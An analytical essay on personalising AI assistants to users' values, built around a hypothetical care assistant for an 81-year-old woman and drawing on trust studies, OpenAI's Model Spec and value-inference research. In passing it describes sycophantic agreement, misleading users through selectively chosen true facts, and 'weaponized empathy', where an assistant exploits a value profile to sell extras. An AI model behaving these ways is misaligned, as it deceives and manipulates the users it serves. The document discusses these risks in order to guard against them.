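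People respond to whether a system is on their side. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026) had 400 Americans play a game in which they could send up to ten tokens to another player. The tokens tripled, and the other player decided how many to return. Participants sent an average of 6.32 tokens to an AI "partner" that "wants what's best for you", but only 3.47 to an AI "opponent" said to want what was best for itself. The gap was smaller with human players, who received 6.31 tokens as partners and 4.85 as opponents. The stakes were low, at a penny per token, and the words "partner" and "opponent" may have contributed to the gap. The experiment tested benevolence rather than shared values, but it suggests that people are especially wary of a machine with its own aims.

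An assistant that shares its user's values will sometimes have to disagree with them. Suppose the teacher, who cares most about fairness, is about to refuse a student an extension after granting one last week to another student in the same position. A sycophantic assistant would write the refusal and praise her consistency, while one that shared her concern for fairness would mention the other student. Many of the people who told Cheng's assistants about a conflict presumably valued the relationship, and an assistant that valued it as much as they did might have advised some of them to apologise. How an assistant behaves when its user is about to act against their own priorities is therefore better evidence of a value match than how much it agrees with them.

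### A test for over-reliance

To test whether matching values leads to warranted trust or only to more trust, researchers need assistants that are sometimes wrong. They could give each user an assistant that expresses either the user's values or different ones, and have it advise on unrelated factual questions with two possible answers. Half of its advice would be correct and half incorrect, in random order. Users would answer each question before seeing the advice and again afterwards. The advice would have to contradict the user's first answer equally often in every condition, because otherwise researchers couldn't separate the effect of shared values from the effect of agreement.

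The table shows invented results, as the percentage of cases in which users end up with the answer that the assistant recommended.

| Invented data | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant with the user's values | 90% | 60% |
| Assistant with different values | 70% | 40% |

Users follow incorrect advice 20 percentage points more often when it comes from the matching assistant, so the match increases over-reliance. They also follow its correct advice 20 points more often, so the match reduces under-reliance by the same amount. They are no better at telling good advice from bad, because they follow correct advice 30 points more often than incorrect advice with either assistant. That gap would have widened if their trust had become more appropriate.

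The effect of this extra reliance depends on how accurate the assistant is. If 80% of its advice is correct, users of the matching assistant get 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% of the answers right, compared with 68% for users of the other one. If only 40% is correct, they get 60% right, compared with 64%. Researchers who tested only a good assistant would therefore conclude that matching values improves decisions, while those who tested only a bad one would conclude the opposite. To avoid this, researchers should report both columns. Neither a trust rating nor an average performance score can replace them, as with the robot that raised trust without significantly improving performance.

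The experiments by He and colleagues come closest to this test, because their matched and mismatched fact-checkers were sometimes wrong. People clearly over-relied on them, changing their trust in a headline even after a wrong or inconclusive verdict. The chatbot's politics made little difference overall, which suggests that users may over-rely on any chatbot that cites sources and sounds confident. But the fact-checkers searched the web in real time and made their own mistakes, so the researchers did not randomly assign which headlines got a wrong verdict. Those headlines may also have been the hardest to judge without help. A task with a definite answer would give more control. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), for instance, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule while a chatbot gave them feedback that either confirmed or challenged their guesses.

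Factual questions alone would not fairly test the argument for delegation, so the test should also include choices that depend on values. For example, researchers could measure how a user weighs price against comfort, then have both assistants recommend hotels. The recommendation that best fits the user's weights would count as correct. Users who treat matching values as evidence should prefer the like-minded assistant for hotels but rely on both equally for train times. If users also prefer it for train times, even after seeing that the two are equally accurate, they are trusting it more than its values justify.

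## Deciding what to personalise in an assistant

Designers who want an assistant to match its user's values must first decide which parts of its behaviour may vary between users. Suppose a company is building a care assistant that reminds older people who live alone to take their medicines, books their appointments, and writes to their relatives and doctors. One user, Vera, is 81 and cares more about her independence than her safety, but her daughter, who pays for the assistant, would put safety first.

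### From tone to facts

The company could let the assistant adapt to Vera at four levels.

| Level | What Vera might want |
| --- | --- |
| Tone | Short messages without pet names |
| Priorities in trade-offs | A plan that lets her walk to the pharmacy alone, despite some risk of a fall |
| Moral limits | A message telling her daughter that she took a tablet she skipped |
| Factual claims | Agreement that she no longer needs the tablets |

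Tone is the safest level to personalise. Vera can tell at once if the messages are too chatty, and a wrong guess does little harm. The gain in trust may be small, though, since users did not place more trust in the chatbots tested by Eder and colleagues when the chatbots matched their personalities. A personalised tone can also turn into agreement, as when an assistant opens every reply with "Exactly!" The company should let users choose length, formality and language, but not constant approval.

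The case for personalising is strongest for trade-offs. Facts alone can't determine how much risk of a fall a walk is worth, and Vera bears most of that risk herself. The main argument against personalising is that the assistant may misjudge her, and a wrong profile can serve her worse than a sensible average would. In one of Bhat and Shi's experiments, an average suited a group of similar students about as well as individual profiles did. Personalising is worthwhile only where users differ and the assistant has good evidence of how they differ.

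Moral limits are harder to personalise. People disagree about ethics, and a company that fixes every limit imposes its own morality on all its users. But a false message about the tablet would also affect Vera's daughter, who might act on it and hasn't agreed to be misled. A workable compromise is to let users tighten the limits freely, but loosen them only where this harms nobody else. Vera could rule out gelatine capsules or appointments on a holy day. She could also tell the assistant to keep her tablets private, because staying silent is different from lying. She could not have it lie to her daughter or turn away carers because of their nationality.

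An assistant has almost no reason to personalise factual claims. Whether Vera needs her tablets depends on her health, not her opinion, and an assistant that adopted her opinion would be sycophantic. It should take account of facts about her, such as her other medicines, and it can adapt its explanations to her. But an assistant that knows how much Vera loves her independence could mislead her with true statements, by listing every benefit of walking and leaving out the icy pavement. It should choose which facts to tell her according to the decision she faces, whatever her profile.

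### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

A company that builds on a commercial model also has to work within the limits set by the model's maker. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

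OpenAI sorts its rules by who can change them, as it already did in its *Model Spec* (2025). Root-level rules come only from the Spec itself, so neither Vera nor the care company can change them. Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that a user can override a user-level rule by saying so, while a guideline is a default that even an implied wish can override. The update moved a rule about controlling and reporting side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may change little in practice. The change deserves attention in a care assistant, where side effects often fall on relatives.

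The update also changed how far models should adapt without explicit instructions. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* ("OpenAI's Model Spec now governs remembering"), reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences. Models may use what they remember about a user, but an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. They also should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. For example, if Vera asks for a taxi on one rainy day, the assistant shouldn't assume she always wants one.

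OpenAI leaves much of this to users on principle. It argues in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if its models obeyed only the instructions the company considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". These are still statements of intent, and Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied, Claude usually supported users' values, and most of its strong resistance was to harmful requests. A care company that builds on either firm's model would need to test how its assistant responds when Vera asks it to lie about a tablet.

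*Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, proposes letting users adapt a model to themselves, but only within bounds set by governments and the organisations providing the model. OpenAI's arrangement is similar. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

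This ranking doesn't protect Vera from her daughter. The care company is the developer, so it could write the daughter's preference for safety into its instructions, which would outrank Vera's own. The assistant would resemble the care robot in Hegemann and colleagues' scenarios, which enforced its purchaser's goals. To prevent this, the company needs a rule about what the bounds contain as well as who sets them. For example, it could promise that Vera's priorities come first whenever she bears the risk and can make the decision.

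### What an AI learned from a month of conversation

The company could measure Vera's priorities with Schwartz's questionnaire, but it could not tell from a high score for security whether she wants the assistant to phone a neighbour when she doesn't answer. It could also infer her priorities from what she says each day, which takes none of her time but gives her less control over what it concludes.

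Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this second approach with their Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit. In summer 2025, twenty people chatted with Day, a companion chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. They sent an average of 159 messages over about three and a half weeks. Day's instructions were to talk like a good friend and did not mention values. An AI then used the conversations to map what each person had talked about, answer questions on their behalf and fill in Schwartz's questionnaire for them. Participants examined the results in a long interview.

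The AI extracted 2,207 topics, from work-life balance to cheap chicken recipes, and noted how positively each person had spoken about them. Eighteen of the twenty agreed that their map was accurate. Some saw connections in their lives that they hadn't noticed, but others said it overemphasised whatever they had happened to discuss, and one pointed out that her job was only part of her life.

To test how well the AI could speak for people, Yun and colleagues had it answer five questions in four ways. One question was about wealth and another was about community versus individual freedom. Participants wrote the other three, which were questions they would ask a potential friend, such as what love means. They rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me") without knowing how the AI had produced it.

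| Basis of the AI's answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person's conversations | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's questionnaire | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of the person | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Yun and colleagues conclude that conversations worked better than the questionnaire, but the overall difference was only about 0.2 points, too small to establish with twenty people. For a designer, the more useful finding may be that 57 questionnaire answers did almost as well as weeks of conversation. The ratings also combine an answer's content and style, so an answer could score well by copying someone's phrasing while getting their position slightly wrong. Even answers based on random values scored above 3, partly because they were general and agreeable.

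The AI did less well when it filled in the questionnaire. It gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. A die roll would come within one point between a third and a half of the time. Yun and colleagues also measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.48 across the nineteen values, with a median of 0.26.

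Freedom of thought had the lowest score, although the AI's guess was within one point 75% of the time. Most of these participants probably cared about thinking for themselves, so a high guess was usually close. But a personal profile is meant to show how one person differs from another, and guessing high for everyone doesn't show that.

Some of the errors would be serious in a care assistant. The AI tended to treat a value as unimportant to someone who hadn't mentioned it. For example, it rated one man's concern for his country's security 2 out of 6 because he had never brought it up, but he had rated it 5. It also read too much into small details, citing one participant's cheap kebab as evidence about how much he valued wealth. It rated one woman 6 for avoiding shame and reported 95% confidence, but she had rated herself 3. A newer model might avoid the kebab mistake, but it still couldn't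 recover views that a person never expressed.

The participants' own answers were not perfect either. Some had misread questions, and one Korean participant said she tended to choose the middle of the scale. When they compared the two value charts without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers and five preferred the AI's.

Explanations made the AI's conclusions more persuasive, even when those conclusions may have been wrong. The man who had rated national security 5 began to agree with the AI after reading why it thought he cared little about the issue. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues rightly treat this as evidence of how people perceive AI, not of how accurate it is.

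Seventy percent of participants said they did not feel uneasy seeing their conversations analysed, but 85% were concerned about companies creating value profiles. One participant said Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background. The participants were young and were recruited through the researchers' own networks, so Vera's generation might react differently.

### When the assistant should ask

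When Vera's priorities conflict, the assistant can ask her instead of relying on a profile. OpenAI's rules favour asking in unclear, sensitive or expensive cases. Cornelißen describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. Asking about everything would make the assistant useless, so designers need a rule for when to ask.

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's guess is wrong, *L* the harm from acting on a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of interrupting. If an answer from Vera would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

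*pL* > *c*

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Vera would rather walk than take a taxi, so *p*, the chance that it guesses wrong, is 0.1. If interrupting her to ask does 1 point of harm and an unwanted taxi does 5, the expected harm of guessing is 0.5, and the assistant should go ahead without asking. Suppose it is also 90% sure that she would want her daughter to know about a missed tablet, but telling her daughter against Vera's wishes would do 100 points of harm. The expected harm of guessing is then 10, so the assistant should ask.

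The rule only works if the assistant's confidence matches how often it is right. An assistant that is 95% confident but right 60% of the time would estimate the expected harm in the daughter's case at 5 points when it is 40. The company can check this by comparing the assistant's stated confidence with the choices users later make.

How the assistant asks also matters. A question like "You'd want your daughter to know, wouldn't you?" pushes Vera towards one answer. Yun and colleagues suggest asking people what they think before showing them the AI's conclusion, which would also have helped the man who changed his mind about national security.

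### Putting the profile to work

Once the company has a user's profile, it must decide how the assistant will apply it. The simplest method is to add instructions to the prompt, such as "Vera puts independence before safety." Vera can read these and change them immediately. But instructions give poor control over how strongly the assistant expresses a value. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study often objected that the AI had the right value but exaggerated it. Given the instruction that Vera loves her independence, an assistant may mention it in every message. Instructions can also have unintended effects on other parts of a response. Yun and colleagues cite research in which a chatbot speaking as Muhammad Ali produced considerably more toxic text than one speaking as Martin Luther King Jr.

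Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of Vera's choices. It can produce more consistent habits than a line in a prompt, but designers have little control over what the model learns from them. If Vera chose taxis in January because of the ice, the model might learn that she likes taxis. Removing a mistaken lesson is also harder than deleting a sentence from a prompt. Attachment is another problem. Yun and colleagues cite research in which people strongly personified chatbots fine-tuned on their personal data and expected consideration the chatbots could not give.

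Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes, by adding a pattern associated with a trait such as caution. Designers can adjust its strength, but they may not know what else the pattern affects. Steering also applies to everything the model writes while it is on, so steering towards independence could weaken a warning about an overdose. It requires access to the model's internals, which the makers of closed models don't usually provide.

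For foreseeable trade-offs, the company could withhold the profile from the language model. The model would list and describe the options, and a separate program would rank them using Vera's weights. Suppose there are three ways to get her tablets, each scored from 0 to 10 for independence and for safety. If independence has weight *w*, an option's total score is *w* × independence + (1 − *w*) × safety.

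| Option | Independence | Safety | Total for Vera (*w* = 0.7) | Total for her daughter (*w* = 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walk alone | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Walk with a neighbour | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Have them delivered | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

Walking alone ranks first for any weight above 0.5, so the recommendation is the same whether Vera's weight is 0.6 or 0.8. The assistant needs to ask her only when the weight might be below 0.5. This method keeps the user's profile from changing the facts and makes the reason for a recommendation easy to check. But it can't handle a conflict that nobody anticipated, and the scores depend on judgement, since someone has to decide that walking alone in winter is a 5 for safety.

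### What to show the user

The company could simply show users a description of the assistant's values, but it would need to know how the description affects them. Gao and colleagues tested three versions of such a description in a writing experiment in India and the United States. The table shows how much the AI's share of the text differed between participants who saw each version and those who saw no description.

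| What participants saw before writing | India | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chart of the AI's values | −30% | −48% |
| The same chart, after questions about their own values | −19% | −11% |
| A chart comparing the AI's values with their own | −6% | −18% |

The average drop across the three groups was 20%, but only the first group's was statistically reliable. The researchers appear to have treated each person's two texts as independent, which would make that result look more certain than it is. For Indian participants who saw the comparison, one figure in the paper would imply a 25% drop, but only the 6% in the table fits the overall average.

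Gao and colleagues expected the comparison to reduce reliance most, because it would show people exactly where they differed from the AI. They suggest it may instead have made the AI seem more like a person, or oversimplified people's values. The chart may have worked mainly as a general warning, since most of the AI's suggestions were neutral on the values shown in the chart. People who saw only the chart also wrote texts that were less alike, with an average similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.53 for those who saw no chart and 0.58 and 0.60 in the other two groups.

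A general warning would help Vera very little, because she should rely on the assistant less when it guesses at her priorities but not when it reminds her about her tablets. An explanation attached to a particular decision would be more useful. The assistant could say that it planned the walk because she told it in March that she wanted to keep going out alone, and that it would suggest a delivery if safety mattered more to her. Yun and colleagues recommend explanations like this, with reasons on both sides, the AI's level of certainty and links to the evidence. OpenAI's rules also require models to give full and accurate answers to questions about how they used personal context.

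Users will also correct an assistant without being asked. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan and colleagues, 2025), as described by Yun and colleagues, looks at people who notice discriminatory statements by their AI companions and try to correct them. Such corrections give users some influence over values that the developers got wrong, but people can only correct what they notice. Vera would notice an insulting remark about her Polish carer, but not that the assistant had stopped suggesting Polish carers.

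If the assistant insults Polish carers, it needs fixing for everyone, including users who don't object, so storing the correction only as one of Vera's preferences would also be wrong. The company should separate corrections that express a user's priorities from those that report a fault, and have staff review the reported faults.

### Objections to building a profile

An assistant with a profile of Vera's values can use them to persuade her. For example, it could sell her an expensive alarm by telling her that the alarm will keep her out of a care home. Yun and colleagues call this "weaponized empathy" and note that an AI can mirror someone's values perfectly while acting against their interests. Human salespeople do this too, but they argue that people are better at detecting another person's motives than an AI's. Showing the assistant's reasoning isn't enough, because even the participants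 who could read the AI's reasoning had no way to tell whose interests it served. A better safeguard is to keep the profile out of sales and renewal messages, and let outside auditors compare what the assistant recommends with and without it.

A profile is also a privacy risk, especially if the company infers it from months of conversation. The best way to reduce this risk is to store less. A care assistant needs a few weights and some explicit wishes, but not Vera's political opinions. Yun and colleagues want users to be able to see what a system has inferred, limit it and withdraw it. The assistant must also share information only where it is appropriate. In an example from OpenAI's rules, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and it must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Vera may want her doctor, but not her daughter, to know about a fall.

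Several worries about personalisation concern its effects on users over time. One of Yun and colleagues' participants warned that a mirror can become an echo chamber. If Vera's assistant only suggests what she already likes, she may never hear about a walking group that would give her company and safety. But an assistant without a profile can narrow people's views too. Gao and colleagues describe earlier research in which AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more uniform and more Western. The company can reduce the risk by personalising the order of the options but not which ones appear, and by always including one that suits a different priority.

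A user's values can also change, or appear to change. Yun and colleagues warn that a system may record someone's exam stress as a permanent trait. After a bad fall, Vera might want deliveries for a month and then be annoyed when the assistant keeps ordering them. The assistant should record when it made each inference, let old inferences expire and ask again after a major event. It should not try to work out what she "really" wants and act on that. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model can help a user reflect, for example before sending an angry email, but must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made.

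Consent works least well as an answer to objections about other people. When Vera complains about her neighbour's drinking, the assistant learns something about a person who never agreed to use it, and Vera can't consent on the neighbour's behalf. Yun and colleagues found the same problem when participants talked about a mother's politics and a roommate's habits. The company can stop the assistant from building profiles of the people Vera mentions, but the assistant may still need to remember that the neighbour has a spare key. Fixed bounds seem the best available answer here. The assistant can use such a fact for the task it relates to, but not against the neighbour, whatever Vera prefers.

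### Testing the care assistant

Before launch, the company should find out whether Vera's own profile helps her more than an average profile would. It could recruit users with different priorities and ask each of them to make twenty everyday decisions without advice. The assistant would then make three recommendations for each decision, one using the user's own profile, one using the average profile and one using the profile of someone with different priorities. If users' own profiles predict their choices no better than the average profile does, the company has no reason to collect individual profiles.

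Users would then work through a second set of simulated decisions with one of the three profiles, without knowing which. They would rate their trust and both parts of perceived alignment, which are whether they felt understood and whether they accepted what the assistant did. Some of the assistant's factual advice would be wrong, to test for over-reliance, but none of the wrong advice should concern users' actual medicines.

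The other tests can use simulated conversations, which the company can run in large numbers.

| Test | Comparison | Result that should stop the launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit | Recommendations from the user's profile and the average, against the user's own choices | The user's profile does no better |
| Facts | The same medicine question with opposite profiles | A dose, interaction or warning changes |
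| Reliance | Wrong factual advice accepted with a matching and a different profile | Users accept more of it with the matching one |
| Other people | Requests to deceive, expose or exclude someone, with and without a profile | The profile makes the assistant more willing |
| Persuasion | Offers of paid extras with and without a profile | The profile affects what the assistant tries to sell |
| Control | Decisions before and after a user changes or deletes a priority | The assistant keeps following the old one |

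A small test without failures is weak evidence that failures are rare. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n*. An assistant that answers 300 medicine questions without an error could still have an error rate of 1%. At that rate, a user who asks ten such questions a week would get about five wrong answers a year. Three thousand questions without an error would lower the limit to 0.1%.

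The company should also decide in advance how much extra over-reliance it would tolerate, and launch only if the results rule out a larger increase. It should not launch if users trust the assistant more with their own profile but its recommendations fit them no better.
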